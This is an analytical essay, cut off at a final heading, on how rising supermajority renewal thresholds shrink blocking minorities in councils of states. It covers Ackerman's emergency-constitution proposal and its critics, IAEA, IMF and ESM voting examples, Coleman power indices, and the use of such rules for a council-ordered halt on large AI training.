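# Blocking minorities under rising renewal thresholds in councils of states

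## How a rising threshold shrinks the group that can end a measure

A rising renewal threshold lets a council adopt an emergency restriction for a limited time and then extend it, but each extension needs a larger majority than the one before. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed such a "supermajoritarian escalator" for national legislatures, starting with a simple majority and rising to 60, 70 and then 80 percent. The rule is meant to make emergency powers hard to keep. As the majority needed to keep a measure in force grows, the group that can end it shrinks, and in a council whose members are states that group may be only a handful of governments, or even one. Some published proposals for AI governance would leave the decision on an emergency halt to such a council.

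In a council of states, governments hold the seats and decide by voting. The United Nations Security Council has 15 members, the Council of the European Union 27, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, 35. Their voting rules differ considerably. According to an informal review, Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), about 45 percent of intergovernmental organisations in the period after the Second World War used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted votes.

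An emergency measure is a temporary restriction, such as a six-month halt on training the largest AI models, that lapses on a set date unless the council extends it in a renewal vote. Opponents of an ordinary law need a majority to repeal it, but a lapsing measure ends if the council does nothing. In September 2025 the Security Council voted on a six-month extension of the sanctions relief that Iran had under the 2015 nuclear deal. The draft failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. Sanctions relief is not an emergency restriction, but a restriction with an expiry date would end the same way if the vote to extend it failed.

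The threshold is the number or share of votes a proposal needs to pass, which the academic literature on voting power calls the quota. A blocking minority is a group too small to pass a proposal but large enough to stop one by withholding its votes. The United States Senate has many blocking minorities because most legislation needs 60 of its 100 votes to pass. Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald (2024) point out in *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* that any group of 41 to 59 senators is too small to win, and so is the group of remaining senators.

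The members of a blocking minority need not agree on anything except withholding consent. Supporters of a halt on AI training have to agree on a single text, including its scope, duration and exemptions. One opposing government may find the text too strict, another may find it too weak, and a third may be holding out for a concession on something else, but all three votes count toward the blocking minority.

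The Greek parliament provided an example in December 2014, though with parties in place of states. Electing a president required 180 of 300 votes, so 121 members could prevent it. The government's candidate got 168. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (Koki and Leonardos, 2018) describes the other 132 members as belonging to the radical-left SYRIZA, the populist-right ANEL, the Communists, the far-right Golden Dawn and part of a small centre-left party. During the 2012 coalition talks, the Communists had refused any cooperation with SYRIZA, and Golden Dawn had ruled out joining any government. The 132 members forced an early election even though their parties could not have governed together.

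States can vote against a measure because of who proposed it, even when they agree with its aims. In March 2026 Russia put a draft before the Security Council that urged all parties to the war in the Gulf region to stop fighting. Latvia's ambassador said that her country agreed with the draft's aims but voted against it because Russia had proposed it, Mishra (2026) reports in *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*.

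### The count when every member has one vote

Suppose a council has *n* members with one vote each, and the threshold is a share *t* of all members. A proposal passes if it gets at least *q* votes, where *q* is the smallest whole number at or above *tn*. (For a simple majority, *q* is the smallest whole number above *n*/2, since a tie fails.) To stop the proposal, opponents must leave fewer than *q* members on the other side. The smallest group that can do so has

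*b* = *n* − *q* + 1

members. Game theorists call such a council a "*k*-out-of-*n* simple game", the name that *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016) uses, with *k* in the place of *q*.

In a council of 15 members with a 70 percent threshold, renewal needs 11 votes, since 70 percent of 15 is 10.5. The smallest group that can block renewal therefore has 15 − 11 + 1 = 5 members. If only four members withhold their votes, the other 11 can still renew the measure, but a fifth holdout leaves ten possible votes and the measure lapses.

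| Threshold | 5 members: to pass | 5 members: to stop | 15 members: to pass | 15 members: to stop | 35 members: to pass | 35 members: to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| 60 percent | 3 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 15 |
| 70 percent | 4 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 25 | 11 |
| 80 percent | 4 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 28 | 8 |

In a council of 15 that renews measures by simple majority, stopping a measure takes eight members. Eight is a majority, so there is no blocking minority. At a threshold of 60 percent, seven members can block renewal, and at 80 percent four can. In a council of 35, the number needed falls from 18 at a simple majority to eight at 80 percent, or from just over half of the members to less than a quarter.

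A rising threshold can end a measure even if no state changes its vote. Suppose that ten of 15 states consistently support a six-month halt and the other five oppose it. The council adopts the halt by ten votes to five and renews it by the same margin at 60 percent, where nine votes are enough. The next renewal needs 11 votes, so the halt ends after a year, although two thirds of the council still support it. The same would happen in a council of 35 with 11 steady opponents.

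The Security Council normally needs nine of 15 votes, or 60 percent, to adopt a draft, so seven members can block one without a veto. On 30 December 2014, seven members blocked a Jordanian draft on ending the Israeli occupation, which got eight votes. The United States and Australia voted against it, and Lithuania, Nigeria, South Korea, Rwanda and the United Kingdom abstained. Sievers and Daws (2015) explain in *Draft resolution on Palestine receives only eight affirmative votes* that the American vote did not count as a veto, because a veto is a permanent member's vote against a draft that would otherwise have passed. They also note that Australia, South Korea and Rwanda left the Council at the end of that month, so the same draft might have received nine votes in January. In a council with rotating seats, a blocking minority can therefore form or dissolve between two renewal votes even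 if no government changes its position.

With equal votes, a state has a sole veto, meaning it can stop a proposal alone, only when the number of votes required, *q*, equals the number of members, *n*. This requires a threshold above 93.3 percent in a council of 15 and above 97.1 percent in a council of 35. An 80 percent threshold produces a sole veto only in councils of four members or fewer.

### Rounding in very small councils

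As the table's columns for five members show, some steps don't change the number of votes required. A simple majority of five is three votes, and so is 60 percent. Seventy percent is 3.5, which requires four votes, and 80 percent is exactly four. Although the rule has four steps, adoption and the first renewal therefore both need three votes, and every later renewal needs four.

Raising the threshold does not always increase the number of votes required, because each vote is a large share of the total in a small council. In a council of five, each vote is worth 20 percentage points, so a ten-point rise may not require another vote. In a council of seven, 60 and 70 percent both require five votes. In a council of ten, 60 percent requires six, the same as a simple majority. In councils of 11 or more, each of these steps adds at least one vote. Among smaller councils, this is true only of those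 with nine members.

Rounding also makes some thresholds higher than they appear. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* page gives two thresholds for the number of member states, 55 percent for most proposals and 72 percent for those from neither the Commission nor the High Representative. With 27 members, 72 percent is 19.44, so 20 states must agree, which is 74 percent. In a council of 15, a 70 percent threshold requires 11 votes, or 73 percent. Drafters can avoid the problem by specifying a number of votes, as the Security Council's nine-vote rule does, but they then have to revise the number whenever the membership changes.

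### All members, members present, or votes cast

A percentage threshold also needs a base, commonly all members of the council, the members present at the meeting, or the votes cast for or against. Suppose a council of 15 votes on a renewal at 70 percent while three members are absent and three others abstain. If the base is all members, the measure needs 11 votes and fails, because only nine members are voting. If the base is the 12 members present, it needs nine votes, so all nine voters must vote yes. If the base is votes cast, it needs seven.

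When a threshold is measured against all members, an abstention or an empty seat has the same effect as a "no". The IAEA board's recent votes on Iran show how much this can matter. The board passed resolutions in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026 (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*; Reuters, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks, diplomats say*, 2026; The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026). China, Russia and Niger voted against all three, and the votes differed in the abstentions.

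| IAEA board vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting | For, as share of all 35 members | For, as share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 54% | 86% |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 66% | 88% |

None of these was a renewal vote, and the board's normal rule is easy to meet. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, most decisions need a majority of governors "present and voting", which excludes those who abstain. If an emergency measure had the same support and the count covered all 35 members, the November result would pass a simple majority but fail at 60 percent. The June result would meet 60 percent exactly, and the September result would fall two votes short of 70 percent. If only votes for and against counted, all three would clear 80 percent.

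The choice of base also determines whether a state has to oppose a measure openly to end it. In September, 23 members voted in favour. With a threshold of 70 percent of votes cast, opponents would have needed ten votes against, so seven of the eight abstainers would have had to publicly join China, Russia and Niger in voting against. At 80 percent, three would have been enough. If the threshold had applied to all members, the abstainers could have ended the measure at either percentage by continuing to abstain.

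Counting only votes cast can let a few members carry a measure that most of the council declines to support. The IAEA board needs two thirds of its governors, or 24 of 35, for a quorum, but governors who attend and abstain still count toward it. If 24 governors attended and 16 of them abstained, a vote of seven to one would meet an 80 percent threshold with the support of a fifth of the board.

One treaty can use both bases. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of all member states can decide matters of substance by two thirds of those present and voting if consensus fails, but the 41-member Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members. That is 28 votes, so 14 members can block a decision by abstaining. FDD (2021), an advocacy think tank in Washington, complained that frequent abstainers made this threshold harder to reach, and classed 38 states as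 frequent abstainers and 27 as adverse voters. It was arguing for American pressure on the abstainers, and the classification is its own, but it is right that abstentions make two thirds of all members harder to reach.

Some members cannot vote. In September 2026 one IAEA board member did not vote because it was behind with its payments, and in June Venezuela could not take part. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members whose debts reach two years' contributions also lose their vote unless the conference excuses them. If the threshold is calculated from a total that still includes such a state, its missing vote has the same effect as a "no", whatever its government thinks. In a council of 35 with one such member, renewal at 80 percent still requires 28 votes, but only 34 states can supply them, so seven opponents can block it instead of eight.

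The effect of an abstention can change from one threshold to the next. In the Council of the EU, an abstention counts as a vote against under qualified majority voting but does not prevent a decision under unanimity, according to the Council's *How does the Council vote?* page. If a rising threshold there ended in unanimity, a state that could help end a measure by abstaining at 72 percent would then have to vote against it. However, EU Monitor's *Council decides by unanimity* explains that under unanimity the Council cannot vote at all if a member is missing, although a minister may act for one absent colleague.

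So far, each state has had one vote and the council has made one count. Under weighted voting, members have different numbers of votes, for example in proportion to the money they have paid in. Under a double majority, a proposal must pass two counts. In the Council of the EU, for example, it needs the support of 55 percent of member states, and those states must represent 65 percent of the EU's population.

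## The original proposal and whether its argument carries over to states

Ackerman (2004) proposed the rising renewal threshold in *The Emergency Constitution* as part of a response to terrorism. He expected attacks on the scale of September 11 to recur and feared that each would bring a new round of repressive laws. He wanted governments to have unusual powers for only a short time after an attack, above all the power to detain suspects on weaker evidence than courts normally accept.

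### Ackerman's timetable

The executive can act alone only until the legislature has had time to consider the matter, which is one week if the legislature is in session and two weeks at most if it is not. The emergency then expires unless a majority of legislators approves it, and their approval lasts two or three months. Extending the emergency for another two months requires 60 percent of the vote, the next two months require 70 percent, and every two-month extension after that requires 80 percent.

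| Stage | Threshold | Lasts | Members who can stop it, legislature of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | none | up to 2 weeks | – |
| First approval | simple majority | 2 to 3 months | 50 |
| First renewal | 60 percent | 2 months | 41 |
| Second renewal | 70 percent | 2 months | 31 |
| Later renewals | 80 percent | 2 months each | 21 |

If every stage runs its full length, the first vote at 80 percent comes about seven and a half months after the executive first acts. In *This Is Not a War*, a reply to his critics, Ackerman (2004) predicted that emergencies would end within six or eight months in all but extreme cases.

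After an emergency lapses, the threshold for declaring a new one falls on the same schedule. If the last vote required 80 percent, a new emergency requires 70 percent after two months, then 60, then a simple majority. Without this provision, a simple majority could immediately declare a new emergency and restart the thresholds at their lowest level.

Ackerman compared his rule with simpler time limits. A Roman dictator held office for six months and could not renew the term. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of 90 days and one 60-day extension. Ackerman objected that the Polish emergency ends even if the danger continues, which invites the government to break the law. In Israel, parliament can renew an emergency every year by simple majority, and the country had been under one since its creation when Ackerman wrote. A rising threshold lies between these models, because an emergency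 can continue indefinitely, but only if an overwhelming majority keeps renewing it.

### His reasons for raising the threshold

Ackerman's first concern was that emergencies become normal. A vote every two months forces politicians and the press to ask again whether the emergency is necessary. He did not think repeated votes were enough, because a majority that keeps voting yes can also make emergency powers seem ordinary. The harm also grows with time. Six months in detention disrupts a person's life far more than a week does, so he thought a longer emergency should need broader consent.

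He expected the 80 percent step to end almost every emergency. He argued that modern societies are too fragmented to sustain that much agreement for long unless terrorists strike repeatedly and with devastating effect.

Another reason was the risk of abuse by the party in power, which can campaign on the emergency and tell voters not to change leaders in a crisis. As the threshold rises, ever smaller opposition parties can block the emergency's renewal. Even if they let it continue through an election, the governing party can no longer present itself as the country's saviour, because everyone can see that it needed the opposition's votes.

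Expecting harder votes should also make the executive more careful from the start. A president who will need 70 percent in a few months has reason to restrain officials whose conduct might anger the public. Ackerman thought minorities would particularly benefit. Each wave of terrorism casts suspicion on some part of the population, and where that group has political influence, its representatives can help end the emergency. He expected this check to work better in Europe than in the United States because Europe had larger Arab and Muslim minorities.

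Finally, the rule makes it politically safer for doubters to oppose renewal. Just after an attack, a legislator who cares about civil liberties can show resolve by voting for the emergency, which would pass anyway. Months later, the same legislator can vote against renewal and say that two votes in favour were enough. In Ackerman's example, the emergency ends with 79 votes for renewal and 21 against.

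To show that there were enough such legislators, he cited a scorecard from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an advocacy group, covering 15 votes in the House of Representatives. In the Congress that passed the USA PATRIOT Act, the main American security law after the September 11 attacks, 115 members sided with the ACLU on 80 percent of the issues. If renewal requires the votes of 80 percent of the House's 435 members, 88 members can block it.

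### Secrecy and the opposition

Ackerman admitted that his rule gives the executive a stronger motive to hide facts. Mass arrests after an attack inevitably catch innocent people. A government that needs only its own party's votes may survive the bad publicity, but one that needs opposition votes has a strong reason to classify the embarrassing cases.

His remedy was to put the opposition in charge of oversight. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees and nominate three candidates for each chair, from whom the governing party would pick one. The executive would have to give the committees complete and immediate access to its documents. Before each renewal vote the committees would report to the other legislators, in secret session if necessary, and they would decide how much the public should learn. When the emergency ended, an inquiry with an opposition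 chair and majority would report within a year.

### South Africa's 60 percent rule

Ackerman found one existing rule of this kind, in section 37 of South Africa's constitution, and called it the first in the world. Its drafters had experienced a long state of emergency under apartheid. A simple majority in parliament can approve an emergency for at most 21 days and, within that time, extend it once for up to three months. Every later extension also lasts at most three months but needs the votes of at least 60 percent of the National Assembly's members.

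He praised the principle but doubted that one step was enough. A renewal threshold restrains a governing party only if it is higher than the party's share of the seats. In the 1999 election the African National Congress won 266 of the Assembly's 400 seats. Renewal at 60 percent takes 240 votes, so the party could have extended an emergency indefinitely on its own. The other parties had 134 members between them, too few to reach the 161 needed to block it. At 70 percent, renewal would take 280 votes, and 121 members could block it.

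Ackerman kept the renewal thresholds of 60, 70 and 80 percent in his later book, *Before the Next Attack*. A review in the American magazine Commonweal said the book is more about threats from the government than threats to it.

### The objections

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004), both constitutional lawyers, doubted that brief, sweeping powers were the right response to terrorism. They thought that much of the useful work, such as better translation and sharing of intelligence, was undramatic and had to go on all the time. Emergency powers are too broad for that work and end too soon. They also pointed out that terrorists can learn from a public timetable how long to wait.

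Tribe and Gudridge also questioned whether the votes would restrain the majority. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on group decisions, they argued that people who largely agree tend to move toward a more extreme version of their shared view, and that repeated deliberation and supermajority rules may strengthen this tendency. Undecided legislators might then join the majority instead of checking it. Ackerman replied that Sunstein's research on juries was weak evidence about professional politicians, who hear competing arguments every day. If supermajority rules did produce widespread agreement, he added, they would also make it easier to override presidential vetoes and amend the constitution. Tribe and Gudridge had presented polarisation only as a possibility, and neither side had evidence from a legislature that used a rising threshold.

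Tribe and Gudridge also predicted that the public would see declarations of emergency as empty political exercises. Ackerman thought this unlikely, because legislators would have to answer to constituents angered by curfews and detentions, and would face them again at every renewal. Another critic, the legal scholar David Cole, pointed out that Congress had failed to review each emergency every six months, as the National Emergencies Act of 1976 already required. Ackerman answered that under the 1976 law an emergency continues even if Congress neglects its review. Under his rule the powers would lapse without a vote, so the president would have to demand one. This part of his argument does not depend on a rising threshold, since an expiry date with renewal by simple majority has the same effect.

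The New York Review of Books raised a different problem, that officials could ignore the scheme and use other legal powers. Ackerman agreed in his reply, writing that a president with broader powers under other laws would never ask for a declaration of emergency, so the new law would have to repeal those powers.

Vermeule argued in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006) that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. On this view, a proposal defeats itself if it depends on motives or political opportunities that its own diagnosis rules out. Posner and Vermeule, in *Inside or Outside the System?* (2013), illustrate this mistake with a scholar who claims that all officials try to maximise their power, then asks judges, who are also officials, to solve the problem by adopting better rules.

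The objection applies to the rising threshold because Ackerman distrusts legislators in a panic but relies on them to restrain themselves. If fear and ambition lead them to grant lasting powers, they have little reason to pass a law that limits those powers, or to leave it in place after the next attack. Ackerman had conceded some of this two years before Vermeule wrote. He hoped that Congress would pass the law in a calm period, but acknowledged that a majority might repeal it in a panic or pass other laws to get around it. He also accepted that no voting rule would work unless a substantial minority was willing to use its veto.

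States face a different version of this problem. As Posner and Vermeule note, international law governs institutions but depends on those same institutions to enforce it. However, if a treaty fixes the thresholds and is hard to amend on this point, a majority of the council cannot repeal them during a crisis. States that expect to face restrictions also have a selfish reason to want a rising threshold. A frontier AI state, one that hosts leading AI developers or computing resources, might accept a council with the power to order a halt only if it could later help to end the halt. Vermeule's objection is much weaker here because such a state can support the rule without any public spirit. But the state would be trying to protect its own industry, whereas Ackerman wanted to protect people from their government.

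### Governments in place of legislators

The doubters in Ackerman's argument are individual legislators who gradually lose patience with an emergency. Delegates to a council of states vote on instructions, so their votes normally change only when their governments decide to change them. Ackerman recognised a similar difference within Europe, where party leaders usually decide how deputies vote. A council of 15 states resembles a parliament with 15 equally sized, strictly disciplined parties.

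With so few independent decisions, chance has a larger effect on whether renewal passes. Suppose that renewal requires the votes of 80 percent of members, and that each member independently has a 10 percent chance of withholding its vote. Renewal would fail less than once in a thousand attempts in a legislature of 100, but about once in 18 in a council of 15.

| Members | Needed to stop renewal at 80 percent | Chance of failure if each member withholds with 10 percent probability | Chance of failure if each member withholds with 30 percent probability |
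|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 35 | 8 | 2% | 87% |
| 15 | 4 | 6% | 70% |
| 5 | 2 | 8% | 47% |

A small council is also more likely to renew a measure that lacks the intended level of support. If each member has a 30 percent chance of withholding its vote, a legislature of 100 almost always ends the emergency, while a council of 15 renews it about three times in ten. These figures are not forecasts, because governments do not decide independently of one another. They do show that Ackerman's 80 percent threshold is a less reliable test of broad agreement among 15 governments than among 100 legislators.

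Ackerman's argument about political cover carries over to states fairly well. A government can support a halt straight after an accident, when its public is frightened, and withdraw its support later. Where abstaining is enough to block renewal, a government has even more cover than the legislators in Ackerman's proposal.

The expectation of milder measures also carries over to states, but exemptions complicate it. A coalition that needs 12 of 15 votes at a later renewal has reason to avoid unnecessary restrictions from the start. But it can also win over a reluctant government by exempting that country alone. The measure then becomes milder only for the states whose votes are in doubt.

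Ackerman wanted legislators to renew or end all emergency powers in a single vote, so that the public could see who was responsible. Cole had objected that different powers may need different time limits. In a council, a single vote also makes it easier for states with unrelated complaints to form a blocking minority, because a state that dislikes one part of the halt has to vote against the whole halt to get rid of it.

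### When the danger does not fade

The claim that societies are too fragmented to sustain 80 percent support also seems plausible for states, at least on contested questions and where abstentions count against a measure. In each of the three IAEA board votes on Iran, fewer than 70 percent of the members voted in favor.

Ackerman's reason for wanting emergency powers to end is harder to apply to states. He assumed that the need for these powers declines over time. Security services know little just after an attack, so they detain people on suspicion, but he gave them only 45 or 60 days to produce proper evidence against each detainee. Officials and the public can assess the risk more calmly if no second attack follows, but another attack can revive enough fear to secure the 80 percent vote needed for renewal.

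A halt on dangerous AI training may not follow this pattern. The danger could stay the same or grow during the halt, for example because computing power becomes cheaper. And if the halt prevents accidents, no new accident will renew support for it. Governments would then face the highest threshold after months without an accident, which they could take as proof either that the halt was working or that it was unnecessary. The criticism that emergency powers end too soon therefore applies more strongly to a halt than it did to detention. A rising threshold is better suited to an emergency measure that gives governments time for a specific task, such as investigating or negotiating permanent rules, than to one that has to last as long as the danger does.

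The two cases also differ in what remains after a lapse. When one of Ackerman's emergencies ends, the state still has its police, criminal law and courts, and judges return to the ordinary standards of evidence. After a council's halt ends, the only international limits left are those that states have agreed separately. Supporters can keep restrictions at home or continue the halt among themselves, but they cannot bind the states that refused to renew it. If those states host much of the dangerous activity, a small blocking minority can undo most of the measure's effect.

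### No opposition, and a veto for the restricted state

A council of states has no governing party that could exploit an emergency to win the council's next election. Individual governments may use an emergency in their domestic campaigns, and a large group of states may use one to hold back a competitor. A blocking minority could check the second kind of abuse. However, its members can include the most powerful governments in the council, whereas the minorities in Ackerman's examples are often weak or vulnerable.

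Ackerman's remedy for secrecy also depends on an opposition. A council could come closest to this by giving states that voted against the last renewal a majority of seats on an oversight committee. But different parties may hold the important information. In Ackerman's scheme, the executive holds the facts and wants the emergency to continue, so it is tempted to hide evidence of harm. In an AI halt, much of the evidence about training runs and computing centres would come from the states that host them, and a host state that wants the halt to end is tempted to hide evidence of danger. An oversight committee led by opponents of the halt would have little reason to uncover that evidence. The council would need inspectors with their own access, and a committee in which supporters and opponents both had enough seats to demand documents.

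The position of the restricted party changes most when the scheme is applied to states. Tribe and Gudridge called it an injustice that Ackerman's scheme leaves the powers of Congress and the president largely intact while suspending the rights of the people most likely to be detained. Those people have no vote on the emergency and must hope that legislators will defend them. In a council of states, the government whose industry bears the heaviest restrictions may hold a seat and vote on its own case.

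Ackerman welcomed a growing veto for targeted groups because they were easy victims of a frightened majority. The same argument can support a state that others have singled out unfairly, but it is much weaker for a state that the council has restricted because its companies endanger everyone else. The voting rule applies equally to both cases, so the restricted state needs fewer allies at each renewal in either one. With equal votes in a council of 15, it needs seven allies to stop the first approval and three to stop a renewal at 80 percent, though with weighted votes it may need none.

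## Weighted votes, sole vetoes and measures of voting power

Many councils give some states more votes than others. Whether a minority can block a renewal then depends on which states are in it, as well as how many, and one large state may be able to block a renewal alone.

### When a state gains a sole veto

Suppose a state holds a share *w* of all the votes in a council, so that the other members hold 1 − *w* between them. If 1 − *w* is at least as large as the threshold *t*, the others can renew the measure without that state. If it is smaller, they cannot. The state therefore has a sole veto when

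*t* > 1 − *w*.

A state with 25 percent of the votes gains a sole veto once the threshold exceeds 75 percent, and a state with 10 percent gains one once it exceeds 90 percent. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices*, states the same condition in numbers of votes: a member can block alone if it has more votes than the total minus the number needed to pass. If all states have equal votes, each state's share *w* is 1/*n*, which gives the thresholds calculated earlier for councils of 15 and 35.

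Several states can also block together if their combined share of the votes is larger than 1 − *t*. Under simple majority, exactly half of the votes is enough to block, because a tie fails.

As the threshold rises, states gain sole vetoes, starting with the largest. Under Ackerman's steps, a state with more than 40 percent of the votes gains a sole veto at the first renewal, a state with more than 30 percent at the second, and a state with more than 20 percent at the third. No more than four states can each hold over 20 percent of the votes, so a rule that stops at 80 percent never creates more than four sole vetoes.

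### The International Monetary Fund and the European Stability Mechanism

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives its 191 members votes mainly according to their financial contributions. Most decisions of its highest body, the Board of Governors, need half the votes. Some need 85 percent, including amendments to the IMF's founding treaty, changes to members' contributions, and the extension of an emergency suspension of some IMF rules.

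The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes, according to IMF figures cited in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025). The other 190 members have 83.51 percent, so they cannot reach 85 percent without the United States. Japan, the next largest member, has 6.14 percent and would gain a sole veto only if the threshold rose above 93.86 percent. Forethought also lists the United States as the only country with a veto over these decisions.

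If the threshold were 80 percent, the United States would need a partner to block a decision, and either France or the United Kingdom, with 4.03 percent of the votes each, would be enough. At 85 percent, the United States can block a decision alone only while it holds more than 15 percent of the votes. The IMF adjusts vote shares as members pay for agreed increases in their contributions.

The World Bank's main lending arm also requires 85 percent of the votes to amend its charter. The United States held 16.05 percent in April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* page, so it has a sole veto there too. In the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, an amendment needs three fifths of the members and four fifths of the votes. The United States held 9.56 percent of the votes in that fund at the end of 2025, too little to block an amendment alone.

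The European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's rescue fund, allocates votes according to each member's share of its capital. Its most important decisions require mutual agreement, so any member can block one by voting against it. In an emergency, the ESM treaty allows 85 percent of the votes cast to approve financial assistance. After Bulgaria joined in June 2026, the ESM published new shares for its 21 members. Germany has 26.51 percent, France 19.91 and Italy 17.49, so only these three keep a sole veto under the emergency rule. Spain, with 11.62 percent, needs a partner to block a decision, and Belgium's 3.40 percent is just enough to bring their combined share above 15 percent.

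A new member can remove an existing sole veto. Before Bulgaria joined, France had 20.06 percent of the votes and could stop any decision that needed 80 percent, the ESM's ordinary qualified majority. Bulgaria's share is 0.74 percent, but its entry reduced France's to 19.91. The other members now have 80.09 percent and can outvote France if they all agree.

An abstention can give another member a sole veto when the threshold applies to votes cast. If Germany abstained from an emergency vote, the other ESM members would hold 73.49 percent of all voting rights. Spain's 11.62 percent would then be 15.8 percent of the votes cast, enough to block the decision alone.

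The next table shows the fewest members that can block a proposal if all members vote, both with the actual vote shares and with one vote per member.

| Threshold | IMF, actual shares | IMF, one vote each | ESM, actual shares | ESM, one vote each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 9 | 96 | 3 | 11 |
| 60 percent | 6 | 77 | 2 | 9 |
| 70 percent | 4 | 58 | 2 | 7 |
| 80 percent | 2 | 39 | 1 | 5 |
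| 85 percent | 1 | 29 | 1 | 4 |

In the IMF, weighting has a much larger effect than the threshold on how many members it takes to block a proposal. The nine largest members can block one even when only a simple majority is required, whereas with equal votes it would take 29 members to do so at an 85 percent threshold. But many small states can oppose a measure together and still be unable to block it.

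### A council of five states

In an example council with 100 votes, state A has 30, B has 25, C has 20, D has 15 and E has 10. The table lists the smallest blocking groups, meaning those that could no longer block if any member left.

| Threshold | Votes needed to stop renewal | Smallest blocking groups |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 50 or more | AB, AC, ADE, BCD, BCE, BDE |
| 60 percent | more than 40 | AB, AC, AD, BC, BDE, CDE |
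| 70 percent | more than 30 | AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BD, BE, CD |
| 80 percent | more than 20 | A, B, CD, CE, DE |

At a simple majority, no state can block alone, and the only pairs that can block are A with B and A with C. At 80 percent, A and B each have a sole veto, and any two of C, D and E can block together. For example, D and E together have 25 votes, which leaves the other three states with 75, five fewer than renewal requires.

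State E needs two partners to block when the threshold is a simple majority or 60 percent. At 70 percent it needs only one, which must be A or B. At 80 percent, C or D is also enough.

When the other states' votes exactly equal the threshold, whether a state has a sole veto depends on whether the treaty requires "at least" or "more than" that percentage. At 70 percent, A has no sole veto, because the other states have exactly 70 votes and can renew without it. If the treaty required "more than 70 percent", A could stop the renewal alone. The same change at 80 percent would give C a sole veto.

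### Counting swings

The list of blocking groups shows who can end a measure, but not how often a given state's consent is decisive. Voting power researchers measure this by counting coalitions. A coalition here is any set of states that vote in favour, and it wins if it has enough votes. Five states can form 32 coalitions, including the one with no members.

A member has a swing in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member. At 70 percent, for example, A, B and C win with 75 votes but would lose if any of them left, so each has a swing. If D joins them, they have 90 votes, and only A and B have swings because the coalition would still win without C or without D.

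| Threshold | Winning coalitions | A's swings | B's | C's | D's | E's | All swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 15 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| 60 percent | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| 70 percent | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| 80 percent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed three measures based on these counts. For a council of *n* members, let *W* be the number of winning coalitions and *s* the number of swings a given member has. Then:

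- the council's power to act is *W* / 2ⁿ, the share of all coalitions that win;
- the member's blocking power, which Coleman called the "power to prevent action", is *s* / *W*, the share of winning coalitions that would lose without it;
- the member's power to initiate action is *s* / (2ⁿ − *W*), the share of losing coalitions that would win if it joined.

| Threshold | Power to act | A's blocking power | B's | C's | D's | E's |
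|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60 percent | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 70 percent | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 80 percent | 0.13 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A member with a sole veto has a blocking power of 1, because no coalition can win without that member. At an 80 percent threshold, only four coalitions win, and A and B belong to all of them, so each has a sole veto.

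By contrast, the power to initiate action falls as the threshold rises, so a state that gains a veto also finds it harder to get anything passed. A's power to initiate falls from 0.53 at a simple majority to 0.40, 0.25 and finally 0.14, and E's falls from 0.18 to 0.07.

John Maynard Keynes raised this point in 1943, during the negotiations that created the IMF. Leech recounts that the United States, which then expected to hold 33 percent of the votes, wanted major decisions to require four fifths. Keynes preferred simple majorities. He argued that the American rule would make it harder for the United States to get changes it wanted as much as it would help it block changes it disliked. Gold-producing countries, for example, might be able to stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar. The Americans insisted on a veto because they did not trust the new institutions.

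Keynes's warning applies only in part to a measure that lapses by default. A state that wants a restriction to end doesn't need to pass anything, so losing power to initiate action does it little harm. The loss harms states that want the restriction to continue, which could include a large state that hopes to keep a competitor under control.

### Why the smallest state's power dips

E's blocking power falls from 0.20 to 0.17 at the first renewal, then rises to 0.25 and 0.50. It falls at first even though any group that can block at one threshold can also block at every higher one.

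E has a swing only when the other supporters fall short by no more than its ten votes. At a simple majority, this happens with three pairs: A and C (50 votes), A and D (45), and B and C (45). At 60 percent, the two pairs with 45 votes fail even with E's help, but A and C still win if E joins them. A and B, whose 55 votes were enough at a simple majority, now need a third state, which can be E. E's swings therefore fall from three to two.

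The number of winning coalitions also falls, but only from 15 to 12, so E's swings make up a smaller share of them. At 70 and 80 percent, E still has two swings, while the number of winning coalitions drops to eight and then to four. Each swing therefore counts twice as much at 70 percent, and four times as much at 80 percent, as in a council where 16 coalitions win, and E's blocking power reaches one half at 80 percent.

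At 60 percent, E can still stop a measure in every way it could before. The coalitions ADE and BCE, which E could have defeated by withdrawing, can no longer win even with E's votes.

### Why a share of total power misleads

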